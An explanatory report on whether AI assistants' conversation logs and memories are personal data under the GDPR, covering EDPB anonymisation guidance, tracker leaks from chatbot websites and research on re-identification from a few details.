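# Are AI assistants' conversation logs and memories personal data?

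## What AI assistants keep, and how the law defines personal data

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The company that runs the assistant usually stores the text of each conversation, along with details such as when it took place and on what device. Many assistants also store facts or short summaries about a user, called memories, and reuse them in later conversations. In the European Union, what a company may do with these records depends on whether they are personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It does not apply to anonymous information.

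Conversation logs and memories are usually personal data for the company that runs the assistant, because users sign in. Each account includes a name, an email address or a phone number, and the account number links every conversation and memory to that person.

Records are harder to classify once they are no longer linked to an account, or once they pass to people who never had that link. A provider might remove the account numbers and keep the text to train its next model. It might also send conversations to a contractor who grades the answers, hand them to a court, or publish them for researchers. The text can still show who wrote it, and the times of the messages may also help identify the writer. Whether such records are still personal data depends partly on what a determined reader could work out, which researchers can test, and partly on how much effort counts under the law.

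### What the records contain

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Theodore Christakis (2026), a law professor in Grenoble, compared the privacy policies, help pages and settings screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood in February 2026. Besides typed text, the data he covers includes uploaded files and images, voice recordings, device and browser identifiers, IP addresses, rough location, memories, and the flags that safety systems attach to a conversation. He worked from public documents and did not audit anyone's systems, so his findings show what providers reserve the right to keep and do, which may differ from their actual practice.

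One hypothetical user is a hydrologist who lives in a small town and works for the regional water authority. She asks an assistant about her work, a rare illness she has, and a custody dispute with her former husband, mostly on weekday evenings once her daughter is asleep.

| Kind of record | What it is | What the hydrologist's might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | What she gave when she signed up or paid | Name, email address, phone number, date of birth, payment card |
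| Conversation log | The stored text of what she and the assistant wrote, with timestamps and account or session codes | Questions about a flood model for a named river; a list of symptoms and doses; a draft letter to her former husband's lawyer |
| Memory | Facts or summaries that the assistant reuses later | That she is a hydrologist, has the illness, has a daughter, and expects a custody hearing in March |
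| Usage data | Records of how she uses the assistant, apart from the text | Sessions from Monday to Friday between 20:30 and 22:30; a phone and a work laptop; an IP address that places her near the town; a thumbs-down on an answer about doses |
| Derived labels | Scores and categories that the provider works out from the other records | A safety score for an evening when she wrote that she could not cope; advertising interests in health products and legal services |

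The provider may keep these records for very different lengths of time. Christakis found that at one of the five services, a user who lets the company train on her chats also extends their storage from 30 days to five years, although she can still delete them. A copy that a human has reviewed can remain for up to three years after the user deletes the original conversation, and safety scores may remain for seven years. Depending on the service, the hydrologist could delete the conversation from her bad evening and the provider would still have a reviewer's copy and a score that a classifier computed from it. Several companies now offer "temporary" chat modes, which generally keep a conversation out of the history and out of training but still allow some short-term storage for security and abuse prevention.

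One kind of record can also affect how a company uses another. At two or more of the services, a single click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, it turned personalisation on by default. For users with memory switched on, it chose advertisements using past chats and stored memories. All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations. According to Christakis, only Google, in Gemini, warns users of this in the interface itself.

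### What depends on the answer

Under the GDPR, a controller is the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A controller needs a legal basis for each use, such as the user's consent, a contract with her, or a legitimate interest that her own interests do not outweigh. It must tell her what it does with the data, and she can ask for a copy, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data deleted. The controller must also keep the data secure and report serious breaches to the authorities and sometimes to the people affected. Article 9 further protects health data by forbidding its use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

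If the hydrologist's memory file contains the wrong diagnosis, she can demand to see the file and have the diagnosis corrected. If the same file were anonymous, she would have neither right, and the GDPR would not stop the company from keeping it forever or selling it. Companies therefore have a reason to describe data as anonymous, so regulators have reason to check whether it is.

In Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations sued Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, in Cologne's regional court. The court ordered Snap to stop using personal data from the app's chatbot, My AI, for advertising without a legal basis. A pop-up shown before the first chat had described this use. Each violation can cost the company up to €250,000. Snapchat users give their first and last names and dates of birth when they open an account, so the chatbot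 data is easy to classify as personal. The order treats it that way, which leaves the question of what Snap may do with it. According to Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, the court also required explicit consent for sensitive data, even when users volunteer it unprompted. That would include the hydrologist's list of symptoms. The judgment dates from 17 September 2026, and Hesse (2026), in *Landgericht Köln*, reported a month later that it was not yet final.

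### The definition in the GDPR

Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A person is identifiable if someone can identify them directly or indirectly, in particular by an identifier such as a name, an identification number, location data or an online identifier, or by factors specific to their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. "Any information" covers opinions and mistakes as well as facts, so an assistant's false memory that the hydrologist has an illness is as much her personal data as a correct memory.

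Under Recital 26, part of the explanatory preamble, a person is identifiable if the controller or someone else could identify them by any means reasonably likely to be used, so a theoretical possibility is not enough. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as the cost, the time and the available technology.

Replacing names with codes is a common form of pseudonymisation, which Article 4(5) defines as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, provided that this information is kept separately and protected. Suppose the provider replaces the hydrologist's email address with "user 48213" and stores the table that connects the two in another system. Her logs are now pseudonymised, but they are still personal data for the provider, which has the table. They may not be personal data for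 an outside recipient without the table, as the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted in *EDPS v SRB* in 2025.

Data is anonymous to a given party when that party has an insignificant chance of identifying anyone from it. "De-identified" means only that someone has removed identifiers, and a reader might still be able to find the person. Companies often use the two terms interchangeably.

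The EU is negotiating the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital law that would change parts of the GDPR. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the present definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The wording could still change in the upcoming talks with the European Parliament.

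### Does the information relate to a person?

The most detailed official reading of the definition is in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The guidelines are a draft dated 7 July 2026 and update a 2014 opinion. The Board took comments until 30 October. The July draft still appears to be the current version, since the Board's news from its plenary meetings of 11 and 13 November concerns other texts. Such guidelines do not bind the courts, but these rely heavily on the courts' case law and are a good indication of how regulators will act.

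The EDPB treats information as personal data if it relates to a natural person and that person is identified or identifiable. Information that fails either condition is anonymous. Whether information meets these conditions can depend on who holds it.

Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect, and any one of these is enough. The simplest case is content, where the information is about the person, as in a medical record. The hydrologist's questions about her symptoms relate to her in this way, as do nearly all the memories the assistant stores for her.

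Information about something else relates to a person by purpose if somebody uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate, treat or influence that person. The EDPB's examples are the value of a house when the authorities use it to set the owner's taxes, and the service record of a car when it is used to check on the mechanic. A conversation about a flood model is mainly about a river, but if her employer searched such conversations to judge how well she knows her job, they would also relate to her by purpose.

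Effect covers data that nobody collected to judge anyone, but whose use can still touch a person's rights and interests. Here the guidelines use taxis. A firm gathers their locations to plan better routes, and the same data shows when each driver takes a break. There has to be a concrete possibility that someone will treat the person differently as a result. Usage data from an assistant is much like this. A provider may log session times only to plan its server capacity, yet the hydrologist's times show when she is at home and awake. (They arguably relate to her by content too, since they record something she did.)

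The Court of Justice had already held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written examination answers are his personal data, and that the examiner's comments on them are too. A prompt is somewhat like an answer, and a label that the provider derives from it, such as a safety score, is somewhat like a comment. The comparison has limits, because an examination exists to assess the candidate and most questions to an assistant are not asked to assess the user. Still, it would be hard to argue that a score rating the hydrologist's state of mind does not relate to her.

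Conversation logs also relate to people who never used the assistant. The hydrologist's draft letter to the lawyer is about her former husband and their daughter as well as herself. Neither of them has an account that could identify them, so whether they are identifiable depends on what she typed.

For conversation logs and memories, then, the question of relation rarely causes much difficulty. Nearly all the dispute is about identifiability.

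### Is that person identifiable?

In the EDPB's reading, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. A name is enough to do this but isn't necessary. The draft gives the example of a camera over a busy street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog, so that description identifies him. The hydrologist's details could identify her in the same way, because few people in her town have her illness, perhaps several have a custody case, and there may be only one hydrologist.

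In a harder example, from advertising, several websites send another company a list of the pages each visitor has viewed, labelled with a code derived from the visitor's device settings. They send no names, email addresses or IP addresses. The company uses the codes to follow each visitor from site to site and decide which advertisements to show. The EDPB considers these visitors identifiable to the company because it distinguishes them and treats them differently. By the same reasoning, a provider that deleted the hydrologist's name but kept choosing advertisements for "user 48213" would still be using personal data.

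Data can count as anonymous even if the chance of identification is not zero, but that chance must be insignificant in reality. This depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. The Court of Justice has mostly explained this phrase by excluding means that are impossible in practice, take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or are prohibited by law. The EDPB says to consider how detailed and unusual the records are, who can access them, what other information an investigator would need and how hard it is to get, and what the available technology can do now or will foreseeably do soon.

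Each of the exclusions is narrower than it looks. The EDPB notes that most of the documented techniques for finding people in data already run on ordinary computers within a reasonable time, and it expects AI agents to lower the cost further, including the cost of gathering scattered public information. The possibility that an investigator who lacks the skill could hire someone who has it also counts. The Board assumes that people obey legal prohibitions unless there is good evidence of a concrete risk that they will not, as with criminals who have broken into similar systems before. A contractual promise, such as a licence in which researchers agree not to look for anyone, may support technical safeguards but does not have the force of a legal ban.

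The EDPB also warns against arguing that nobody would bother to identify the person in the data. Motives are hard to prove and they change, and people can identify someone by accident or because an authority makes them. The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone includes rogue employees, journalists and foreign intelligence agencies. It also includes partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours, who often have little access to the data but know a great deal about the person in it. The hydrologist's former husband knows her job, her illness, the state of the custody case and roughly when she has her evenings free. With the account details removed from her conversations, he might need only one page to recognise her, while a stranger might need hours or never identify her at all. Under the guidelines, however, he counts only if he has a realistic way of obtaining the text.

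Whether data is personal can also change over time. If better techniques or newly leaked data make the chance of identification more than insignificant, anonymous data becomes personal again, and whoever is using it is responsible for that use. The Board recommends checking periodically whether the data is still anonymous.

### The three technical tests

For data that is not obviously personal, the EDPB proposes three tests:

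- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no combination of details that belongs to only one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in a different dataset, as Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington, summarises it.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to reach a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual, beyond what general knowledge or facts about the wider population would support.

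A company may run the tests against what particular recipients could realistically do, or against what anyone at all could do. The second approach is simpler and safer, but it can be stricter than the law requires. Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, so the company has to check whether the isolated record, the match or the inference would really allow someone to pick out a person.

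Conversation histories are hard to anonymise. The EDPB writes that, as a rule of thumb, techniques for identifying people work best on individual records with many precise details about each person. A year of the hydrologist's evening conversations might contain several hundred messages, each timed to the second, on subjects that few other people combine. A large dataset does not help the provider much either, because a technique can succeed even if it identifies only one person. If a provider released a million conversations and readers could identify only the hydrologist, the provider would have to treat the whole release as containing personal data, unless it handled her part separately.

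## Names and identifiers in and around conversations

Reading a conversation is the simplest way to find out who wrote it. The hydrologist's draft letter to the lawyer probably has her name and address at the top. A name, an email address or an account number is a direct identifier, meaning that it identifies one person by itself. The data her browser sends while she uses the assistant can also contain direct identifiers.

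### What people type about themselves

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot let users create a public link to a conversation, and search engines and web archives picked up many of these links. For *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 of these conversations in August 2025 and analysed 100,342, 87% of them from ChatGPT. They kept only what the users had written. They first used fixed search patterns to find items with a regular format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced them with coded placeholders. They then used a language model on their own machine to look for 44 kinds of disclosure, including ones with no regular format, such as an employer or an illness.

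The model flagged 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. Locations made up 39% of the disclosures, and profile details, such as names, jobs and family, made up 25%. Another 12% were official identification numbers and account names, and 9% were contact details. Financial details, health details, and passwords or access keys each made up a few per cent. The most common single items were addresses, with 3,429 detections, and names, with 1,492.

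Three privacy experts checked the model by reading 200 of the conversations and settling disagreements by majority. Of the conversations the model flagged, 83% did contain a disclosure (its precision), and it found 69% of the conversations that contained one (its recall). It reported about twice as many locations as the experts did because it counted city names on their own, and it missed many jobs and employers that users mentioned in passing. The real mix of disclosures therefore probably contains fewer locations and more profile details.

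The overall figure of 8% is probably too low as well. The model had cleared 117 of the 200 conversations, but the experts found a disclosure in 31 of those. If the same share of all the conversations it cleared contained a disclosure, the figure for the whole collection would be about 30%. This estimate is rough because the 200 may not be typical. The rate also varies widely between services. The model flagged 7% of the ChatGPT conversations, 10% of the Gemini ones and 37% of the Copilot ones.

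Mollaeefar and colleagues argue that private conversations contain even more, because people chose to share the ones in the collection. This is plausible, since the hydrologist would be unlikely to create a public link to her list of symptoms, but they had no private conversations to compare. Length matters too. The model flagged 20% of the 2,036 longest conversations, and 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. A year of one person's chats is longer still, so it is more likely than any single chat to contain a name.

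Earlier research used WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to publication. Before releasing it, its creators used software to find and remove names and places. Mireshghallah and colleagues examined WildChat and a second collection, ShareGPT, in 2024. Mollaeefar and colleagues report that, in that study, the WildChat conversations still contained many disclosures that only the context reveals. Software that labels individual names and places cannot detect whether a city, a rare disease and an employer together identify one person. WildChat also let users chat anonymously, which attracted a particular kind of user and a disproportionate amount of abusive conversation, so rates found in WildChat may not apply to ordinary accounts.

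### What leaves with the conversation

A conversation that contains no name can still reach other companies with an identifier attached. Most assistants' websites load small programs (scripts) from advertising and analytics companies. These trackers record which pages a visitor opens. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, mostly from the IMDEA Networks institute in Madrid, tested nine assistants in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*. All nine contacted at least one advertising or tracking service, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations in total. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps sent out something from the conversation itself.

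*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the team, working in Spain in May 2026, posed as a user with questions about a medical condition. They varied the cookie choice, the type of account and whether the user shared the conversation. The table combines results from *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) and *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* (Zahn).

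| What left the service | Where it happened | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the conversation | Five websites, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | Nine trackers |
| Title of the conversation | The websites of Grok, Gemini and Le Chat | Nine outside companies, including Meta and TikTok |
| Latest prompt and a screenshot | Grok's pages for shared conversations | Meta and TikTok, and Google by Zahn's account |
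| Text the user typed | Perplexity's Android app | Wingify, a testing service |
| Conversation number | The websites of ChatGPT and Claude | Datadog, a monitoring service |

Grok's conversation links were open to anyone by default, so a company that received one could read the whole conversation. The researchers have no evidence that any tracker did. They planted test links inside Grok conversations, and these received 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries over the following hours and days, according to Cornelißen. The number of visits does not show who or what made them.

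These items were often sent with an identifier that stays the same from one visit to the next. Some identifiers were cookies, small files that a website or tracker stores in the browser, and others were the advertising number that Android assigns to a phone. Several services sent a hash of the user's email address, a scrambled version produced by a fixed formula. The same address always produces the same hash, so an advertising company that already knows the hydrologist's address can hash it and look for a match.

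Refusing cookies reduced the tracking but did not end it. Rijo reports that 80.8% of the outside services stayed active after a refusal. Cornelißen found that trackers kept collecting data at four of the nine assistants, which is more informative because some outside services have nothing to do with advertising. On Claude, a refusal stopped the Meta and Datadog trackers and the forwarding of events to eleven advertising platforms. However, according to LeakyLM, an earlier IMDEA report on four assistants, Claude sent the user's email address and the conversation link to Intercom, a customer-support tool, in every signed-in session, whatever the cookie choice.

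Paying for an account made no clear difference in the nine-service study, which did not cover business plans. But the May report lists one leak that affected only free users. When they were signed in, ChatGPT sent their conversation titles to Google Analytics, even if they had refused cookies. Zahn does not name ChatGPT among the services that leaked titles in the later study. Providers can change their trackers at any time, and the IMDEA team analysed each combination of settings once, so its results describe these services as they were in May 2026.

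Private chats may protect users better than ordinary ones. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) sent the prompt "pregnancy test near me" to 20 chatbots, and 15 of them passed a conversation link or number to an outside company. Seven of the 20 offered private chats. When the researchers repeated the test in that mode, they saw no content or identity reach any outside company, but they sent only one prompt per session. LeakyLM reports that the leaks on the four services it studied also occurred in private or incognito mode.

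### How a title becomes a record about a known browser

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded what the trackers' scripts did inside the browser, which explains how this happens without anyone at the tracking company looking for the hydrologist. In her case, the steps would be as follows:

1. She opens the assistant's website. The page loads an advertising company's script, and her browser stores a cookie from that company with a random number, say 7f31.
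2. She asks whether her medication could affect the custody hearing. The assistant gives the conversation a title, "Medication and custody hearing", and the website uses this as the title of the page.
3. The next evening she clicks on the conversation in the sidebar. The script registers a visit to a new page and reads its title, exactly as it would read a headline on a news site.
4. The script sends the title, the page's address and the time to the advertising company, together with the number 7f31. The company adds them to whatever it already holds under that number, such as her visits to other websites that use the same tracker.
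5. At some point the company also receives her email address, or its hash, with the number 7f31. It can now attach the whole record to her.

After the fourth step, the company still does not have her name, but it can recognise her browser and choose advertisements for it. She is already identifiable to the company under the EDPB's reasoning about visitors whom an advertiser follows by code. Deleting the cookie would give her a new number, but the company could link it to her old record if it received the same email hash again.

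Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbots from the United States in May 2026 and accepted all cookies. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, so any tracker that recorded the address would also collect the prompt. Of the 21 chatbots that sent titles, 19 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and on 15 of them a single company received both.

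On eight of those 15, the email address and the conversation arrived in the same request or with the same identifier, so the company receiving them could link them directly. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the email address together to Meta and ByteDance. On the other seven, the company would have had to match the two less reliably, using, for example, the IP address or browser characteristics. The measurements show what these companies could do with the data, but outsiders cannot see whether they did it. Before the researchers submitted their paper, ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had collected conversation data.

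### When the name belongs to someone else

The 1,492 names in the shared conversations include those of other people whom users mentioned, so the count does not measure how many users named themselves.

Suppose the hydrologist leaves her own name out of the letter but includes her former husband's. The letter is then his personal data for anyone who can tell from the name who he is. It may also identify her, because under the EDPB's draft, a person can be identified by details about other people or objects linked to them. Since a man usually has very few former wives, a provider that removed only her name would do little to hide her identity.

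If the letter says only "my former husband", a stranger can't tell from it who he is. But the provider knows the user's name from her account and could probably find his with a little research, so the same sentence could be his personal data for the provider and anonymous for the stranger.

If the hydrologist asks about her daughter's anxiety at school, the question is mainly about the daughter. It would also relate to the hydrologist by purpose if her former husband's lawyer used it to argue that she is a poor parent.

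Software that looks for names can mistake someone else for the user or miss people whose data the law covers. If the hydrologist pastes in a colleague's CV and asks for better wording, a program might take the colleague to be the user. Mollaeefar and colleagues set their model to ignore public figures, which makes sense for measuring what users reveal about their private lives, but the legal definition of personal data has no such exception. A question about a government minister is the minister's personal data, although it reveals almost nothing about the person who asked.

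### When a household shares an account

Suppose the hydrologist's daughter does her homework with her mother's account. The provider files the daughter's questions under the mother's name and may store a memory that the user is preparing for a chemistry test. If it then shows the mother advertisements for tutoring, it is treating her differently because of that memory, so the memory relates to her.

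Whether the questions are also the daughter's personal data depends on whether someone can tell her messages from her mother's. This is usually much easier than finding one person in a town, because there are only two candidates. One asks about homework in the afternoon, and the other about custody after 20:30. The provider's memory file also records that the user has a daughter, and "the hydrologist's daughter" describes only one child.

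Messages are harder to classify when a couple shares an account and both partners ask about the same subjects at the same hours. If nobody can tell which of them wrote a message, it does not identify its author. But the provider still has the account holder's name and may use the message to choose advertisements for both of them. Under the EDPB's definitions, the message seems to be personal data about at least the account holder, and probably about the partner too if anyone can work out who that is.

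Trackers have the same difficulty, because a cookie belongs to a browser and several people may use one laptop. The title of a conversation that the hydrologist's daughter had could be recorded under the hydrologist's email address. An identifier therefore shows whose account or browser was used, which is good but imperfect evidence of who was typing. A company cannot use that uncertainty to call the data anonymous, since it still acts on the record as if it described a particular person.

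### One identified person in a large dataset

Under paragraph 36 of the EDPB's draft, one identifiable person can make a whole release personal data. The paragraph separates whether a particular record is anonymous from whether the dataset is. Some people in a dataset may have stronger protection than others, but the chance of identification must be insignificant for every one of them.

A low average risk of identification is therefore not enough to make a collection of conversations anonymous. If readers could identify only one person in every 10,000, a release covering a million people would still expose 100 of them. The provider would need a legal basis for publishing the collection, even though nearly all of the conversations might be anonymous on their own.

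The provider may instead remove the identifiable conversations and handle them separately, but it has to find them first. If 8% of a million conversations contained a disclosure and a filter caught 99% of those, it would miss 800. At the 69% recall that Mollaeefar and colleagues measured, it would miss about 25,000. Many of these would contain nothing more identifying than the name of a city, but some could be signed letters. Tools that delete only the names also have to find them first.

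## How few details make one user unique

A filter that removed every name would still leave the hydrologist's job, her illness, her custody case and the times of her evening sessions. Many other people share each of these details, but she may be the only person with all of them. Researchers have a standard way to measure how many details it takes to single out one person.

### What uniqueness measures

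Suppose a dataset has codes in place of names and holds a trace for each person, which is a list of points such as places visited, websites opened or sessions started. A researcher picks one person, draws a few points at random from that person's trace, and searches the dataset for every trace that contains them all. If only one trace matches, the person is unique given those points. The researcher repeats this for many people and reports the share who are unique. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, call this share unicity and write it as ε, with the number of known points as a subscript. If ε₄ = 0.95, four random points are enough to separate 95% of people from everyone else in the dataset.

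A person can be unique in a sample without being unique in the population. Suppose the provider publishes the histories of 10,000 users, and only one of them is a hydrologist with this illness. If the provider has three such users in total, the published history could belong to any of them. If the provider has only one, the history must belong to that user. Even then, a reader can name that user only by knowing or finding out who has these traits.

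### The arithmetic of rare traits

Suppose an assistant has a billion users, and someone knows four traits of the hydrologist, each shared by one user in 200. If the traits are independent, meaning that having some of them doesn't change the chance of having the others, the chance that a random user has all four is q = (1/200)⁴, or one in 1.6 billion. With n users, the chance that no other user has all four is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

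*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) uses this formula for the likelihood that a person is unique. It also defines correctness as the chance of picking the right person at random from all the people who match, which equals (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / nq.

| Traits known | Other users expected to match | Chance that she is unique | Chance that a random pick among the matches is right |
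|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000,000 | practically none | 1 in 5,000,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | practically none | 1 in 25,000 |
| 3 | 125 | practically none | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 53.5% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The chance of finding her rises from almost zero with three of these facts to near certainty with five. With four, the chance of guessing correctly is higher than the chance that she is the only match, because when other users also match, there are usually only one or two of them.

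A rough location rules out most other users. If the searcher knows the user's town, and 20,000 users live there, on average only 0.5 other users in the town will share two of her traits, and 0.0025 will share three.

Real traits are seldom independent, which can change the result a great deal. Working for a water authority is rare among users but common among hydrologists, so anyone who already knows her profession learns little more from her employer. Suppose one in ten of the 125 people left after three traits has the fourth, instead of one in 200. Then 12 or 13 others still match, and a random pick from the matches is right only 8% of the time. Traits that seldom occur together have the opposite effect. If only one in 2,000 of the people left had the fourth trait, she would have a 94% chance of being unique.

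A popular shortcut for judging whether someone can be identified measures their traits in bits of information. A trait held by one person in 200 carries about 7.6 bits, and 33 bits are supposed to be enough to identify anyone on Earth, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) tested this kind of rule on 400 datasets and found that its typical error was about eleven times that of the paper's own model. The rule wrongly assumes that every combination of traits is equally common, when some are shared by many people and others are not shared at all. With the same average of 40 bits per person, a searcher could correctly identify 99% or 45% of the world's population, depending on how common the rarest combinations are.

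### Birth date, sex and postcode

The best-known case of identification from a few ordinary facts dates from 1997. Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in data without names, using his ZIP code, date of birth and sex. She was right, but another man in Cambridge might have had the same three details. Using census data, Rocher and colleagues later estimated that Weld had a 58% chance of being unique, so Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the record had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

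To account for correlated traits, their method first estimates from a sample how common each value is, such as each year of birth, and how strongly each pair of attributes is correlated. It then uses a statistical tool called a Gaussian copula to combine these into an estimate of how common any combination is, including combinations that do not occur in the sample. This estimate replaces q in the formula. The researchers tested the method on 210 populations they had built from census and survey data. When they gave the model only 1% of a population, its estimate of the share of unique people was off by about four percentage points on average.

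The model estimates that 99.98% of people in Massachusetts are unique on 15 demographic attributes. The paper's abstract applies this figure to all Americans. When an attribute changes over time, each value can also count as a separate detail. *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics* covers age, sex and postcode over 11 years, and the risk of identification rose with the length of a person's address history. An assistant's memory file can grow in much the same way if it records that the hydrologist has moved house or changed jobs.

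### Places, purchases, apps and websites

Records of behaviour usually contain many more points than a census form. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), the study that made the measure widely known, uses 15 months of phone locations, recorded hourly and to the nearest antenna. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) repeats the calculation with more recent traces from Japan. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* (Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2021) covers a year of app use in 33 countries, and *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (Oliveira, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers a month of browsing by people in Germany. The table also includes three months of card payments at 10,000 shops.

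| Data | People | What the searcher knows | Share who are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone locations | 1.5 million | Four places and times | 95% |
| Locations in Japan | 100,000 | One place and time | 13% |
| Locations in Japan | 100,000 | Two places and times | 97% |
| Card payments | 1.1 million | Shop and day of four purchases | 90% |
| Apps used | 3.5 million | Four apps, chosen at random | 22% |
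| Apps used | 3.5 million | The four least popular apps | 91% |
| Websites visited | 2,148 | The four most visited sites | 95% |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the datasets differ in size and the searchers know different kinds of things. The browsing figure comes from a very small group. The two results for apps show that much depends on which apps the searcher knows about, because millions of people use the same few apps, while most apps have only a handful of users. Sekara and colleagues consider both of their searchers unrealistic and treat the results as a baseline and an upper bound.

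Uniqueness also varies by country and season. In samples of 20,000 people per country, five randomly chosen apps were enough to single out 67% of Americans but only 41% of Finns. People were more distinctive in June, July and August, when they used more travel and sports apps.

Making the data less precise gives only limited protection. In the card data, suppose the searcher knows only each purchase's approximate price, the 15-day period when it took place, and a group of 350 shops that includes the one where it was made. Four such purchases identify fewer than 15% of people, but ten identify more than 80%.

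### Do the patterns last?

In these measurements, the known points come from the same period as the data. Someone trying to identify a person may have older or newer information, which helps only if that person's habits stay the same.

Oliveira and colleagues split ten hours of each person's browsing into two halves and checked whether the most visited sites in one half could identify the person in the other. The top five sites identified 60% of people, and the top 15 identified 90%. The two halves were consecutive, and the researchers make no claim about longer periods. App habits change over time as people drop some apps and try others. People in Sekara and colleagues' data used 23 apps in an average month but 76 over the year.

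The best evidence that people remain identifiable over months comes from calls and texts. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu, Monti and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 43,606 mobile subscribers. The records showed who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not the content. People appeared as codes, with a new set for each person's records. The researchers trained a neural network to turn a week of someone's contacts into a numerical profile, so that profiles of the same person would be close together. They then took a profile from a later week and looked for the nearest one in the older data.

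After one week, the model identified the right person 15% of the time from direct contacts alone, and 52% of the time when it could also use the contacts of those contacts. After 20 weeks, people's habits had changed enough to lower the second figure to 24%, which is still far above the roughly 1 in 43,606 chance of a random guess being right.

### Objections and replies

Statisticians and companies have disputed what such results prove, partly because published datasets are incomplete. Rocher and colleagues give the example of a health insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 customers, 1% of its customers in California. An employer finds a single record matching a worker's birth date, sex and ZIP code. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers it left out or, if the employer does not know who insures the worker, to someone else in the state.

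This is a good objection to treating every match as certain, but the uncertainty can be calculated. When the researchers' model gave a person more than a 95% chance of being unique in the population, it was wrong in fewer than 7% of cases on average. The insurer therefore cannot rely on doubt alone. The method assumes that the sample is random or that its publisher has weighted it to resemble the population. Neither is true of chats collected from volunteers, so anyone applying the method to them would need census figures or another source to learn how common the traits are.

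Farzanehfar and colleagues found that most people remained unique in a large set of real phone locations. Two known points made 86% of people unique among 200,000 and about 70% unique among a million. These results count against another objection, that uniqueness disappears in very large datasets. El Emam had extrapolated from the card-payment study and estimated that four points would make only about 1% of people unique in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues showed that his method always produces the lowest possible estimate, because it treats everyone who is not unique as having exactly one double. For the million phone users, it predicted 30%.

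Their model estimates that four points would make 93% of people unique in a dataset of 60 million. They also proved a lower limit that does not depend on the model. As a dataset grows, uniqueness falls ever more slowly, so a straight line that continues the slope measured at one million people must stay below the real curve. At 60 million, this line gives 22% with four points and 87% with five. The proof assumes that people's movements are independent of one another, apart from broad patterns such as commuting. The gap between 22% and 93% is wide, but even 22% is far above 1%.

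El Emam's general point, that people are harder to identify in a larger population, is right for some kinds of data. The scaling law of Rocher and colleagues predicts how the share of correct matches falls as the population grows, using the average amount of information about each person and the share of people with very rare combinations of details. For example, if a technique identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000, the law predicts that it will identify about 21% among 10,000.

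The researchers applied the law to several techniques. Methods that recognise people by their writing style or their direct contacts worked well in small groups but deteriorated quickly above 100 to 1,000 people. The writing-style result comes from a test on 500 authors, using a method older than today's language models. By contrast, the law predicts that a simple browser fingerprint, based on details such as time zone, screen size and installed fonts, would correctly identify 75% of four billion devices. These are extrapolations. For machine-learning techniques, the law was typically off by about ten percentage points when used to forecast results for a population ten times larger than the one measured.

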